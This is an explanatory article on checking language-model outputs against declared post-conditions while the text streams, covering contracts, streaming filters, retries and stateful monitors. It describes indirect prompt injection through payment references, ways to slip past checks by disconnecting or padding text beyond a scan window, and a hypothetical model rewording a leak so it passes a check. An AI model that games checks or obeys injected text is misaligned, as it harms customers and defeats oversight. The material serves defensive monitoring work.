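# Checking language-model outputs against declared post-conditions, including while the output streams

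## Post-conditions, streamed text and the moment of release

A post-condition is a declared statement that a program's output must satisfy. "The list is in ascending order" is a post-condition for a sorting routine, and "the reply names no other customer" could be one for a bank's chat assistant. A pre-condition is a statement about the input that must hold before the program starts. Both terms come from the study of program correctness and are decades older than language models. Engineers now apply them to software that calls a large language model, a system trained on text that writes its output one small unit at a time. Checking a post-condition is simple when the software can wait for the complete text and test it before passing it on, but harder when the reader sees the text while the model is still producing it.

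### From proof to checking

*An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) introduced the notation P{Q}R for the claim that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q completes. Its worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. For 17 divided by 5, the remainder r falls from 17 to 12, 7 and 2 while the quotient q rises from 0 to 3. The post-condition is that x equals r + y × q and r is smaller than y. The equation holds after every subtraction, but the inequality becomes true only at the end. Hoare proved both from the text of the program, without running it. The claim assumes that the program terminates, so it does not cover what a run has produced if it stops partway.

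Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, used pre-conditions and post-conditions to divide responsibility between a routine and the program that calls it. In his example, a client gives a Paris courier a package of no more than 5 kilograms and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours. If the package is too heavy, the courier owes nothing. In software, a broken pre-condition is a bug in the calling program, and a broken post-condition is a bug in the routine. Eiffel, the programming language built around this idea, can test post-conditions at run time, when a routine exits. Meyer saw this mainly as an aid to debugging. By default, Eiffel tested only pre-conditions, because developers would normally release a library once they trusted it, and the bug was more likely to be in the newer code calling it.

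A language model's output cannot be assumed to meet its post-condition. The model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it draws one and appends it to the text, so the same question can get different replies. Always taking the most probable token would make replies more repeatable, but it would not provide the kind of proof Hoare had, since nobody can deduce from a model's numerical weights that no reply will ever contain a stranger's address. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the post-condition of a model call "never holds by construction" and holds only where the surrounding program checks it. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) places a layer of contracts around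 every model call and likewise treats their satisfaction as probabilistic. An assistant that kept a condition in 999 replies out of 1,000 would still break it about a thousand times in a million replies.

Writing a condition into the prompt does not check it. Weng and colleagues rank constraints by what can break them. A constraint stated only in the prompt fails whenever the model errs or someone else's text steers the model away from it. If code tests the constraint, it fails only when the test has a bug. The strongest kind of constraint removes the capability, for example by never giving the model access to the relevant tool.

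The same authors measured how well existing software checks its model calls. They examined 496 places in 40 open-source agent systems (programs in which a model chooses actions as well as writing text) where the program calls a model and acts on the reply. One AI agent derived the constraints that each call needed, without seeing the code. Another extracted the constraints that the code enforced, a third compared the two lists, and human reviewers checked the work. In 82% of the places, the code ran some check both before and after the call, but only 5.3% enforced every constraint the call needed, and 72% of the expected post-conditions had a gap. Typically the program checked whether a reply had the right form but not whether its content was admissible.

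These figures count partial coverage as a gap, and they rely on a reconstructed list of needed constraints that other analysts might draw up differently. The reviewers were three of the paper's own authors. Most gaps also looked harmless, with 290 of the 1,697 judged technically exploitable. Despite these limits, the figures show that counting checks is a poor way to find out whether a post-condition holds.

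### Tokens, chunks and release

OpenAI's developer guide *Streaming responses* describes two ways to deliver a model's output. By default, the company's servers generate the whole output and then send it in a single response. With streaming on, they send the beginning while the model is still producing the rest, so the reader can start a long answer before it is finished. The servers send streamed output in chunks, each containing one or more tokens. In OpenAI's sample, the text arrives roughly a word at a time. Chunks don't necessarily break at meaningful points, so a ten-digit account number may be split across three or four chunks, none of which looks like an account number.

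Release is the moment a chunk passes to a recipient, either a person or another program that acts on it, and can no longer be recalled. The event types in OpenAI's guide cover new text, refusals, errors and completion, and none of them withdraws text already sent. A developer could build a command that blanks the screen, but by then a person may have read or photographed the text, or a program may have stored it.

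OpenAI cautions that streaming makes moderation harder because unfinished text can be more difficult to evaluate. It also says that when a developer requests moderation scores along with a reply, the scores arrive only once the full output is available. By then, most of a streamed reply has already reached the reader.

### A bank's assistant

In an invented example, a bank's app includes a chat assistant, and a customer asks it why her balance fell in September. The model outputs a request to use an account-lookup tool. The bank's software runs the lookup and adds the resulting record to the model's context, the text that the model reads before writing anything further. The record contains the balance, the recent payments, and the reference line that each payer typed. The model then writes its reply, which the app streams to the customer's phone. The reply includes a structured payload, a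 block of machine-readable data from which the app draws a table of payments.

The bank declares four post-conditions:

- **C1:** the reply contains no other customer's personal data.
- **C2:** no embedded instruction passes from a tool result into the model's context.
- **C3:** the reply contains a required notice, in this case that the balance may omit pending payments.
- **C4:** any structured payload fits its schema, the formal description of which fields it has and what type of value each field holds.

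An embedded instruction is text in a document, tool result or output that is meant to direct the model or agent reading it. Security researchers also call this indirect prompt injection. Payment references are an obvious place for one, because anyone who sends the customer one cent can write in the reference line that the assistant should tell her to call a certain number. C2 therefore applies to what the tool returned, while the other three conditions apply to what the model wrote.

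### Where a check can sit

In June 2026 Microsoft announced the Agent Control Specification, a published format for specifying which checks run at which points in an agent's work. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft ACS Adds Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) covered it on 4 June. The agent's software, which Microsoft calls the host, pauses at each of eight interception points and sends a snapshot of the situation to a policy engine. The engine evaluates the rules for that point and returns a decision, which the host carries out.

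| Interception point | What the check inspects | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| Agent start-up | Configuration and environment | Settings of the chat session |
| Input | The user's message, before the model sees it | The question about September |
| Before a model call | The full context on its way to the model | Question, earlier messages, account record |
| After a model call | The model's response, before the runtime acts on it | A request for a lookup, or a draft reply |
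| Before a tool call | The tool's name and parameters | Which account the lookup will open |
| After a tool call | The tool's result, before it re-enters the context | The account record |
| Output | The final response, before it leaves the agent | The reply, with notice and payload |
| Agent shutdown | End-of-session conditions, for logging and audit | The closed session |

Three of these apply directly to post-conditions. One is the point after a model call, when the response exists but has not yet had any effect. If the model has asked to look up an account that does not belong to the customer, the host can drop the request here. It can also drop a draft reply here, unless it has been forwarding tokens to the phone as they arrived.

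The natural place to check C2 is after a tool call. The lookup's result normally arrives whole, and the customer sees none of it until the model has read it and begun to write, so checking it first adds only a short delay. Checking here also helps with C1, because a model is less likely to repeat another customer's details if they never enter its context. Microsoft's *Multi-Stage Policy Pipeline*, a tutorial about a financial agent, has a rule that denies any tool result containing personal data. Applied literally, that rule would stop the bank's assistant from using the customer's own balance and payments, which are personal data too. C1 forbids only *other* customers' data, so the check needs the customer's identity, which the snapshot contains only if the host puts it there.

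The output point fires last and checks the final reply, which the engine's documentation, Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, defines as the "assembled final user visible response". This check can catch text that earlier checks cannot, such as a notice that the bank's software adds from a template after the model has finished. None of the eight points fires on a single chunk, so a host that streams has to collect the chunks and submit the assembled reply, as a sample program in the documentation does. If the host also sends each chunk to the customer's phone while collecting them, the output check examines a reply that the customer already has.

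The specification defines where checks run but not how good they have to be. Microsoft describes the engine as deterministic, meaning that the same rules, snapshot and supporting evidence always yield the same decision. But that evidence can come from a trained classifier or from another language model acting as a judge. If the classifier fails to recognise a surname, the engine will make the same wrong decision every time it receives that evidence.

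### What the host can do, and what happens when a check fails

Microsoft's overview page for the *Agent Control Specification*, which is still in public preview, lists five decisions. *Allow* lets the host proceed, and *warn* lets it proceed while recording or showing a warning. *Transform* replaces the original with an altered version, usually one with the offending details redacted. *Deny* requires the host to block. *Escalate* sends the matter to an approval system, such as one where a staff member decides. Microsoft calls these decisions verdicts, but the word is more useful for the earlier finding that a condition is satisfied, violated or not yet decided.

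Three of the five depend on the host not having released the text yet. A program cannot redact a name that is already on the customer's screen, and a clerk's refusal has little effect if the customer has already read the sentence. If the host denies an output after releasing part of it, it can only stop further generation, and the released part stays released.

A check can itself fail, for example when a detection service times out or a judge model returns an answer that the program cannot parse. A fail-closed system treats such a failure as a refusal. Microsoft's design denies the action on any runtime error, and it also blocks an escalation that has no approval system behind it. A fail-open system lets the action through. Weng and colleagues found 146 fail-open gaps in 30 of their 40 systems. In one optional safety gate, a model had to judge whether a proposed action complied with policy,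 and the code approved the action if the model's answer was empty or unreadable, or if the request to the model failed. Five of the six routes through that code ended in approval. Later guards would have stopped the action on an error, but the gate had already converted every error into an ordinary approval.

Failing closed has limits. It covers a check that crashes, but not one that runs normally and misses the violation, because that check raises no error. It also works only if the host acts on the result. Weng and colleagues report that in another of the systems, the policy engine denied an action in every test run, but the code that carried out actions never read the denial. In a stream, failing closed protects only the text that hasn't been released. If the detection service times out at the fortieth chunk, a fail-closed host withholds that chunk, but the customer already has the first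 thirty-nine.

### After the action

A check that runs after an action can control what happens to the result, but it can't undo the action. When the lookup returns the wrong person's record, the host can discard the record before the model reads it, so the customer learns nothing from it. The lookup still happened, but this hardly matters, apart from an entry in an access log. If the bank adds a tool for transferring money, a check on the transfer's result can stop the assistant from quoting the recipient's details, but the money has already gone. Transfers therefore need a check before the call. In Microsoft's financial tutorial, transfers above $10,000 wait for a treasury manager's approval.

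Other toolkits have the same asymmetry. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, lets a developer's code deny a tool call or ask for confirmation before it runs, but afterwards the code can only proceed or transform the result. In Docker's agent tooling, of the hooks that run before and after a tool call, only the first can block. Rewinding the conversation is not a remedy either. Grida describes an agent system that lets users rewind to an earlier message, but specifies that doing so does not undo files already created, commands already run or network requests already sent.

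Sending a chunk to a customer's phone is an action of this kind, and its effect is disclosure. If the fortieth chunk of the reply completes another customer's name, a monitor (the program that checks an output as the model produces it) can uphold C1 only by acting before that chunk is sent. Some designs check the complete reply, some hold back each piece until it passes exact rules, and some let the text stream and stop it if a trained classifier flags it.

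## Judging the complete output, before or after the user sees it

The bank's required notice, C3, may come in the last sentence of the reply, so a checker can't establish that it is missing until the reply ends. C1 is also easier to check on the complete reply, because the words around a name help to show whose name it is. Designers who check the complete reply still have to decide whether to withhold it from the customer until the check finishes.

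In issue 126 of Agent Control, a toolkit for attaching checks to an agent's functions, the contributor abhinav-galileo lists three modes for evaluating streamed replies. (Microsoft's Agent Control Specification is a different project.) In *buffer* mode, the host holds the full response, evaluates it and then releases it. In *post-facto* mode, it sends each chunk immediately and evaluates the text after the last one. In *incremental* mode, it evaluates the text as it arrives, without waiting for the complete output. The contributor rates buffering as strong on safety and simple to build but poor for the reader, and post-facto checking as weak but useful and pragmatic. At that point Agent Control had only the post-facto mode.

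### A contract around each model call

The contract layer that Leoveanu-Condrei proposes is a detailed version of buffering. It works in this order:

1. The developer declares a data type for the input and another for the output. The bank's output type might have one field for the prose, one for the notice and a list of payments. The layer builds these types with Pydantic, a Python library that tests whether data have the declared fields and kinds of value.
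2. The layer tests the input against its type and then runs the pre-conditions. Each is a short function that either returns "true" or raises an error with a descriptive message.
3. After an optional intermediate step, the model generates an output, and the layer tests its type.
4. Post-condition functions test what the type can't express, for example that every payment in the reply belongs to this customer's account.
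5. If a test fails, the layer puts the error message into a corrective prompt and calls the model again. It keeps the messages from earlier attempts in the prompt, to stop the model from cycling between the same mistakes. The developer sets the maximum number of attempts.
6. Whether or not the output passed, the layer finally runs a function that the developer wrote. After a failure, this function can return a safe default of the right type, or it can return the model's raw output as it stands.

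The last step is a fallback, which Leoveanu-Condrei presents as a strength because it keeps the system operating even when a contract fails. For C1, the raw option would be a serious mistake because it makes the system fail-open, sending the customer the replies that the check rejected. The bank would need the safe default, perhaps a sentence that points the customer to her statement.

The paper defines a success probability, the share of independent runs in which every test passes, but reports no experiment or measured value. To simplify reporting, it proposes sorting the tests into families and multiplying the families' pass rates as if they were independent. The result can be far off. For example, if three families each pass 90% of the time and all fail on the same replies, the product is 73% but the true success probability is 90%.

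In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) measured a similar loop. It put a Pydantic schema in the prompt, validated each reply, and on failure called the model again with the error message appended, up to three more times. Nine OpenAI and Anthropic models answered questions from two public datasets, and each question went through three model calls in sequence. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed. The number of attempts varied widely between models. On one dataset, Claude Opus 4.8 needed 3.04 attempts per question and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 7.96, where the minimum was three.

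In the most common failure, with 681 cases, the model wrapped its data in code-block markers and the validator could not parse the result. Removing the markers made only 48.0% of these replies valid. The rest also broke another rule, usually a limit on field length, that was missing from the error message, so a model that fixed only the reported error would fail again. Verma tested only whether replies conformed to a schema, so these figures show how often such a loop has to retry but not how many of the accepted replies were correct.

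### Constraints declared in a query

A database can enforce integrity constraints, rules such as "every order belongs to an existing customer", by refusing changes that would break them. *Semantic Integrity Constraints* (Lee, Chan and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to database queries that use a language model. In the paper's running example, the model extracts each patient's physical exam, laboratory results and medical history from hospital records, summarises the history, and selects the patients who probably have sepsis. The person who writes the query declares what must be true of each result and leaves the method of enforcement to the system.

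A *grounding* constraint requires that a result come from the source. For an extracted passage, the system tests whether the record contains exactly those words. A summary uses different words, so the system needs a fact-checking model or another language model to judge whether the summary agrees with the record. A *soundness* constraint applies to the reasoning behind a result. The model writes out its premises and steps along with its selection, and a second model judges whether the premises come from the input and the steps are valid. A valid written argument does not prove that the model made its selection that way. An *exclusion* constraint bars certain content. The system can check for forbidden words by exact matching, but it needs a model to judge whether a summary contains "test results". The bank's C1 is an exclusion constraint, and C3 is an inclusion constraint, which requires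 certain content. C4 is what the paper calls a domain constraint, which limits a value to a given type, range or format.

The system can enforce a constraint reactively, once the model has produced its entire response, or proactively, during generation. After a violation, reactive enforcement reruns the step up to a declared number of times. If the result still fails, the system can continue with it, leave that record out, or abort the query. In the hospital example, the system retries a summary that mentions test results once. If the new summary also mentions them, the system keeps it and flags it for later inspection. Proactive enforcement might run a fact-checking model after every sentence and, on finding a violation, return to the point just before the violation. This avoids generating the rest of a bad response, but the system can only redo a sentence that it has not yet released.

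Lee and colleagues call their paper a vision and measure nothing. They instead list design goals that they drew up with the Rhode Island Hospital. They propose measuring a check by its precision, the share of flagged outputs that violate the constraint, and its recall, the share of violations that it flags. They treat an exact rule as perfect on both, but that is true only with respect to the rule as written. Their example pattern for dates of birth, for instance, would accept 31 February.

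They also describe a failure that retries cannot fix. A doctor may ask for a grounded list of a patient's conditions in full detail while another rule excludes personal data, and the diagnosis dates and hospital names in that list may be personal data. In that case, no output satisfies both rules, so the system will use up its retries on every such request. They propose analysing constraints for such conflicts and warning the user.

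Constrained decoding is the strongest kind of proactive enforcement, but it guarantees only the form of the output. The software turns a schema into an automaton that tracks which characters may come next, and at each step it blocks every token that would break the pattern. A finished output therefore fits the schema, if the software supports everything the schema contains. Support varies substantially between tools, according to a comparison of six of them that Verma cites. Even when every field is present and has the right type of value, a payload can name the wrong customer as the payee. A schema also cannot express some rules about the data, such as a rule that a stated count must equal the number of items listed. Lee and colleagues point out that an automaton built from the input can constrain content more closely by forcing the output to be an exact quotation from that input, though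 it may still quote the wrong passage. The host therefore still needs to check the meaning of the result and decide what to do when that check fails.

### What retries do to the error rate

Suppose that 80% of drafts satisfy the condition, and that the check passes 98% of the good drafts and 10% of the bad ones, though real detectors' rates vary widely with what they look for. Of 1,000 first drafts, 784 good ones and 20 bad ones pass, a total of 804, or 80.4%. If the attempts are independent, the chance of three rejections in a row is 0.196³, about 0.75%, so slightly more than 99% of requests get a reply within three attempts.

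Of the 804 replies released, 20 (2.5%) are bad, and allowing more retries doesn't change that percentage. Each retry produces a new draft with the same odds as the first, so the drafts that pass on a retry include the same proportion of bad ones. Retries increase the number of requests that get an answer, but the developer can lower the 2.5% only by improving the drafts or the check. If the check passed 5% of bad drafts instead of 10%, the figure would fall to about 1.3%.

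If the fallback after three rejections is to release the last draft, that draft will be bad about 92% of the time. Few requests get this far, but releasing these drafts raises the overall share of bad replies from 2.5% to 3.2%.

Assuming that drafts fail independently is optimistic. Some requests are harder than others, and a model that leaks a name once may leak it again because the name is still in its context. In the extreme case, a fifth of all requests always produce bad drafts and the rest always produce good ones. The average draft quality and the result of the first attempt are the same as before, but retries now do harm because each one gives a bad draft another 10% chance of passing the check.

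| Attempts allowed | Answered, independent attempts | Bad among released | Answered, same requests always fail | Bad among released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.4% | 2.5% | 80.4% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 96.2% | 2.5% | 83.8% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 2.5% | 85.4% | 6.3% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 2.5% | 93.0% | 14.0% |

With unlimited retries, the last column would reach 20%, the same as with no check at all. Real systems probably fall somewhere between the two cases. A developer who sees only how many requests get an answer can't tell from a single attempt which case applies, but second attempts would pass about 80% of the time in the first case and 17% in the second.

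### Retries that include the complaint

*A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes retry systems that discard a rejected output and generate a new one without any information about the failure. The contract layer instead adds the error message to the next prompt, so each retry depends on the previous failure. This is intended to make later drafts better than the first.

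How much an error message helps a model repair its output depends on what the message contains. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested this on 50 small text-adventure games. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and software played it. If a command was impossible, the model could try again, with four calls in total. In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork, but the chest was already open. When the retry prompt contained only the error ("Command 1 is not admissible in the current game state"), a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 14 of the 50 games. When the prompt also included the location of the error, the rejected command and up to twelve commands that would have worked there, the model solved 36. A smaller Llama model went from 8 to 29.

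Most of the gain came from the list of alternatives, since the two models solved 18 and 9 games when given only the location and the rejected command. In a subset of 15 games, neither model solved more games with a limit of eight calls than with four when given only the bare error.

These are toy games and two small models, so the size of the effect may not carry over. If the reason for the effect does carry over, feedback should help more with C4 than with C1, because a schema check can list the permitted values of a field, but no check can list every acceptable sentence about a customer's balance. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *FMC* (2025), a study of translating competition mathematics into a formal language, compared second attempts with and without feedback. Error messages from the formal verifier made almost no difference (four translations passed on the second attempt with them,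 three without), while feedback from a separate consistency check raised overall accuracy by 10.52%. The study suggests that the model may have found the verifier's messages hard to interpret, or that the few problems that failed verification were ill-defined.

Good feedback also doesn't guarantee a good revision. *Feedback Friction* (2025) examined the errors that remained after ten rounds of attempts and attributed 62.8% to 100% of them, depending on the task, to models failing to incorporate the feedback. Another language model classified the errors, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 96% of a sample. These failures resemble those in the right-hand columns of the table, where the same requests fail repeatedly.

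The 2.5% figure no longer holds for later attempts if the model gets feedback. If the feedback raises the share of good drafts to 90%, only 1.1% of the replies released on the second attempt will be bad. But the model can also use the feedback to write a draft that passes the check without fixing the problem. For example, if the feedback is that a reply contains another customer's name, the model might write "your neighbour at number 14" instead. If 80% of the revised drafts are good but 40% of the bad ones pass the check, 9.3% of the replies released on the second attempt will be bad. Ray and Goyal did not test for this. To find out, a developer would have to label a sample of the replies that passed after a retry, separately from those that passed first time.

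If the check misses an error in the first answer, nothing triggers a retry. In a side experiment with 15 programming tasks, Ray and Goyal let the loop run one visible test and kept the full test suite hidden. The Qwen model's first answers all passed the visible test, so the loop never retried the one that failed the hidden suite.

### The case for releasing first

An 800-token reply takes 16 seconds to generate at 50 tokens a second. A host that buffers shows the customer nothing until the reply has been generated and checked. With the independent attempts above and a limit of three, the wait averages about 20 seconds and can reach 48. A host that streams can show the first words almost immediately.

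Developers evidently value streaming. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026) found that 60.3% of 433 agent systems packaged for deployment stream output to clients. But the argument for streaming applies only when a person is reading. In the 40 agent systems that Weng and colleagues studied, which did not include plain chatbots, 71% of model outputs went only to the program itself or to other models. A program that needs a complete payload before it can act gains little from receiving the first half early, so buffering delays it only by the time the check takes.

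Those who release first also point out that a late check is still useful. The bank can use it to find which replies leaked data, inform the people affected and fix the cause. The app can also redact the text on the screen and in the stored conversation, so that nobody else reads it. The value of a late check depends on the condition. If the notice required by C3 is missing, the app can add it below the reply a second later, and the customer has lost almost nothing. But if the reply contained a stranger's account number, a late check can't undo the disclosure to a customer who has already read it.

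### Asynchronous filters on Azure and Bedrock

Two large cloud providers offer a version of releasing first. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two modes for the content filters in Azure OpenAI, the company's service for running OpenAI's models. By default, the service collects a stretch of output, filters it, sends it on if it passes, and repeats this until the end. The service filters all text before sending it, but the reader has the beginning before the model has written the end. In this mode, the service therefore does not judge the complete reply and cannot enforce a condition like C3.

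With the Asynchronous Filter, the service sends every token immediately and runs the filters alongside. When a filter finds a violation, the service sends a signal and stops the stream. Microsoft guarantees the signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, but only for violations that the filter recognises. In English, 1,000 characters is roughly 250 tokens, or five seconds at the speed assumed above. That is long enough to display an account number, and a short reply may be over by then. In the guide's example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the message that reports protected material covers nearly a thousand characters that the service has already sent.

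Microsoft leaves it to the developer's app to redact the text when the signal arrives. It recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, such as the bank's, and the asynchronous mode for uses such as internal development tools and creative-writing assistants. It also warns that its Customer Copyright Commitment might not cover text that the filter flags as protected material only after release. An older version of the guide, *Content filtering*, listed the asynchronous mode as a preview for approved customers. That mode is now open to all, with the same stated limits.

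The Guardrails feature of Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, has a similar pair of modes. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* explains that the default, synchronous mode scans one or more chunks before sending them. Asynchronous mode sends chunks as soon as they are available and scans them in the background. Once it identifies inappropriate content, it blocks the chunks that follow, but AWS gives no figure for how late this may be. Asynchronous mode also cannot mask sensitive information, for instance by replacing a name with a placeholder, so the mildest remedy for a violation of C1 is unavailable in that mode.

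Neither company's guide reports how often violating text reaches readers in asynchronous mode, so a developer has to decide whether to use it knowing the delay it avoids but not the rate of exposure.

### When the reader disconnects

A check that waits for the end of a stream may also never run. abhinav-galileo notes that in Agent Control, the final check runs only after the stream completes normally. If the customer closes the app or loses her connection after the thirty-ninth chunk, the bank has no verdict on any of the text she received, and an audit that counts passes and failures will leave the conversation out. Someone probing the assistant for other people's data could exploit this by waiting until a name appears and then disconnecting.

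The host can close the gap by keeping a copy of each chunk it sends and running the check in clean-up code that executes however the stream ends. Leoveanu-Condrei's layer already runs its fallback in such code. If the stream ends early, the check has to judge a fragment. When the fragment stops before the notice, C3 is undecided, because the notice might have come in the next sentence. When the fragment contains another customer's name, the reply has violated C1 regardless of what would have followed.

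## Checking exact rules before each piece of text is released

A checker can recognise a card number as soon as its last digit arrives, without waiting for the end of the reply. Engineers who want both streaming and a firm check therefore write each condition as an exact pattern and test the text against it before each chunk leaves the server. They usually write the pattern as a regular expression, a formula that describes a set of strings, such as "four groups of four digits with a space between groups". Testing a regular expression requires no model, and the same text always gives the same result.

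The bank can write only part of C1 as an exact rule. It can check for other customers' card numbers by matching a pattern and comparing each match with the customer's own cards, but no pattern covers every sentence that would identify her neighbour.

### A chunk and some earlier text

A check that reads one chunk at a time will miss a number split between two. The common remedy is to check each chunk together with a stretch of the text before it. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for placing checks around a model, works like this. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes the settings that control it:

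- **Chunk size** is the number of new tokens that the toolkit collects before it runs the checks. The default is 200.
- **Context size** is the number of tokens from the previous chunk that the checks read again. The default is 50.
- **Stream-first** determines whether the client receives the new tokens before the checks run. It is on by default.

With these defaults, the checks first read tokens 1 to 200. They next read tokens 151 to 400, which keeps a phrase that runs past token 200 in one piece. The overlap adds little work, since the checks read 950 tokens in total for an 800-token reply.

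Because stream-first is on, the client already has tokens 201 to 400 when the second round begins. If a check fails, the stream ends with an error message and the client keeps the text. This is the release-first approach, applied to 200 tokens at a time. NVIDIA's post *Stream Smarter and Safer*, which introduces the feature, acknowledges that objectionable text may already have reached the user and leaves the calling application to handle it. The post also claims that chunk-by-chunk validation keeps partial outputs from exposing unsafe content, which cannot be true with the setting it recommends.

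Turning stream-first off is only a partial fix. Suppose a card number begins at token 195. The first round of checking includes only the number's opening digits, so it finds no card number and releases them. The second round includes the whole number, because of the overlap, and blocks tokens 201 to 400. By then, the customer has already received the opening digits.

The chunk size also sets the delay. At 50 tokens a second, 200 tokens take four seconds to generate, so with stream-first off the customer waits four seconds, plus the time for the check, before she sees anything. NVIDIA suggests 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, such as detecting invented facts, and says that 128-token chunks reduce the delay but risk missing violations that span chunks. A developer can often calculate how much context an exact pattern needs, but must use trial and error to find the right amount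 for a model that judges meaning.

### How much earlier text is enough

If a pattern can match at most L characters, an overlap of L − 1 characters is enough to find every match. A match that ends in the new chunk has at least one character there, so at most L − 1 of its characters come before the chunk. NeMo's 50-token overlap is more than enough for a card number.

Some rules also depend on the text just before the match. If the window starts in the middle of a 20-digit payment reference, the last 16 digits of the reference can look like a card number. To rule that out, the check also needs the digit before them. According to the manual for PCRE2, a regular-expression library, a program may need to keep text from before a partial match, and the library cannot in general report exactly how much.

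Many useful rules have no maximum match length. For example, a rule might match the words *account holder*, then any amount of text, then an eight-digit number. A check that uses a fixed-size window will miss the match if the words and the number are too far apart to fit in the window together, and no window size prevents this. An attacker who knows the window size can ask the model to put a long paragraph between them, and a wordy model may do so without being asked.

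Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, compared scanning methods for rules that forbid two text patterns from both occurring in a reply, in either order and at any distance. Frost tested each method on 128 constructed cases, with gaps of 0, 64, 256 or 1,024 characters between the two patterns. Scanning each chunk alone found 38 pairs. Including up to 512 earlier characters raised this to 96. The 32 misses equal the number of cases with a 1,024-character gap, which this window could never span. Scanning the entire prefix before each release found all 128, as did buffering the complete reply.

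Scanning the entire prefix is easy to build because the host can call the same function it would use on a finished reply, but it rereads the early text repeatedly. For a reply of n characters in chunks of c, the scanner reads c + 2c + 3c and so on up to n, or roughly n²/(2c) characters in total. Doubling the length of the reply therefore quadruples the work. A reply of 16,384 characters in eight-character chunks needs 2,048 scans, which read about 16.8 million characters in total. Frost measured a median of 829.6 milliseconds for this, compared with 208.3 milliseconds for a reply half as long. A single scan of the finished 16,384 characters took 0.8 milliseconds.

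A single reader would hardly notice even the longest of these times, since a model writing 50 tokens a second needs over 80 seconds to produce that much English text. The checking time becomes a problem when a server handles many readers at once, because at 830 milliseconds each, one processor can check little more than one such reply per second. In Frost's Python implementation, running four or eight streams at once did not raise the number of replies checked per second. Anyone who can make the service produce long replies in tiny chunks can therefore overload it, even if the text never breaks a rule.

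### Keeping the state instead of rereading the text

The first version of Frost's paper used rescanning despite the extra time it takes, and left a faster method to future work. The revised version of August 2026 provides a faster method, replacing the rescan with automata that keep their state from one chunk to the next.

The policy is an ordered list of families, each consisting of two predicates. A predicate here is a text pattern that the text so far either contains or lacks. A reply breaks a family's rule when it contains both predicates, in either order. Requiring both is meant to reduce the false alarms that single keywords cause. The order of the list matters only when one chunk completes two families, in which case the monitor reports the one listed first.

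An automaton reads one character at a time, and its current state records what still matters from the earlier text for matching the pattern. For the word "shape", the state is how many of the five letters have just arrived in order. If a chunk ends in "sha", the automaton starts the next chunk with three letters matched, without rereading them. Intel's *Scanning for Patterns*, part of the documentation for the Hyperscan matching library, describes functions that open a stream, scan it block by block and report matches as they find them. The technique is well established, and Frost's contribution is to apply it to a release policy and prove that the result agrees with the slow method.

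Agreement is difficult because later text can undo a match. If the rule looks for the whole word "color", a text ending in "color" matches, but the match disappears if the next letters are "ful". Frost distinguishes *provisional* matches, which later text may undo, from *stable* ones, which it cannot. Java's pattern matcher has a similar test, requireEnd, which according to Android Developers returns true if more input could turn a match into a non-match. In PCRE2, the programmer can choose a "soft" option, which treats the end of the text so far as a possible word ending and accepts "color", or a "hard" option, which treats the text as incomplete and reports only a partial match.

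A rescan never retains an outdated match, because it starts from the beginning each time. A monitor that keeps its state can store stable matches permanently, but it must recompute provisional ones at the end of every chunk.

Frost illustrates the monitor with a harmless pair of predicates, "color" and "shape". Suppose both must occur as whole words, and the reply arrives in these four chunks:

| New chunk | "color" | "shape" | Decision |
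|---|---|---|---|
| "A color" | Provisional match | Absent | Release |
| "ful sh" | Match undone | Two letters matched | Release |
| "ape, any " | Absent | Stable match | Release |
| "color" | Provisional match | Stable match | Withhold and stop |

After the first chunk, the text contains "color", but the second chunk turns it into "colorful". A monitor that had stored "color" permanently would wrongly block the third chunk, which completes "shape". The comma after "shape" makes that match final, because later text can't remove the word. When "color" arrives in the fourth chunk, both predicates are present, so the monitor withholds the chunk and releases nothing further. The customer has received "A colorful shape, any ".

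The equivalence theorem states that the monitor reports the same family and releases the same text as a scanner that rereads the entire prefix before every release, however the output is divided into chunks. The proof relies on the automaton reading one character at a time, so its state doesn't depend on how the characters are divided. After each chunk, a predicate is present in the prefix exactly when the monitor has stored a stable match for it or the automaton's current state shows a provisional match at the end of the prefix. The two methods therefore find the same predicates present. Since both then go through the same ordered list, they report the same family and make the same decision about releasing the chunk.

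The theorem compares two ways of checking the same prefix, so their verdict can still differ from that of a scan of the finished reply. If the model in the example had been about to write "colorless", the finished reply would not have contained the word "color", and the block would have been a false stop. If "colorless" had arrived in one chunk, both methods would have released it. The decision on a provisional match can therefore depend on where a chunk ends. A host can avoid this by waiting for the next character before it acts on a provisional match, as PCRE2's hard option would require.

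The guarantee also holds only if the host passes every chunk through the monitor in order and sends only what the monitor returns. A host that checks several chunks in parallel, for example, must still keep them in order. In Frost's first version, the guard restarted with each reply, so it could not catch a pair split across two replies.

### What the tests measured

To test the code as well as the design, Frost compared the monitor's decisions with those of full rescanning in 101,653 cases using the production rules and 100,345 using surrogates for those rules. The decisions matched in every case.

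The speed comparison is less one-sided. These are the times for checking a reply of 16,384 characters:

| Chunk size | Monitor with stored state | Full rescan before each release |
|---|---|---|
| 64 characters | 30.2 ms | 96.6 ms |
| 512 characters | 29.4 ms | 12.4 ms |

The monitor reads each character once, so its time barely changes with the chunk size. But it takes far longer per character than the ordinary scanner, which can go through the whole reply in under a millisecond. With 512-character chunks, the ordinary scanner makes only 32 passes and finishes first. Rescanning time is roughly inversely proportional to chunk size, so the two methods should take the same time with chunks of about 200 characters. NeMo's default chunk of 200 tokens is around 800 characters of English, and at that size rescanning would be the better choice for exact rules. The monitor's stored state saves time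 when a host sends text a few words at a time.

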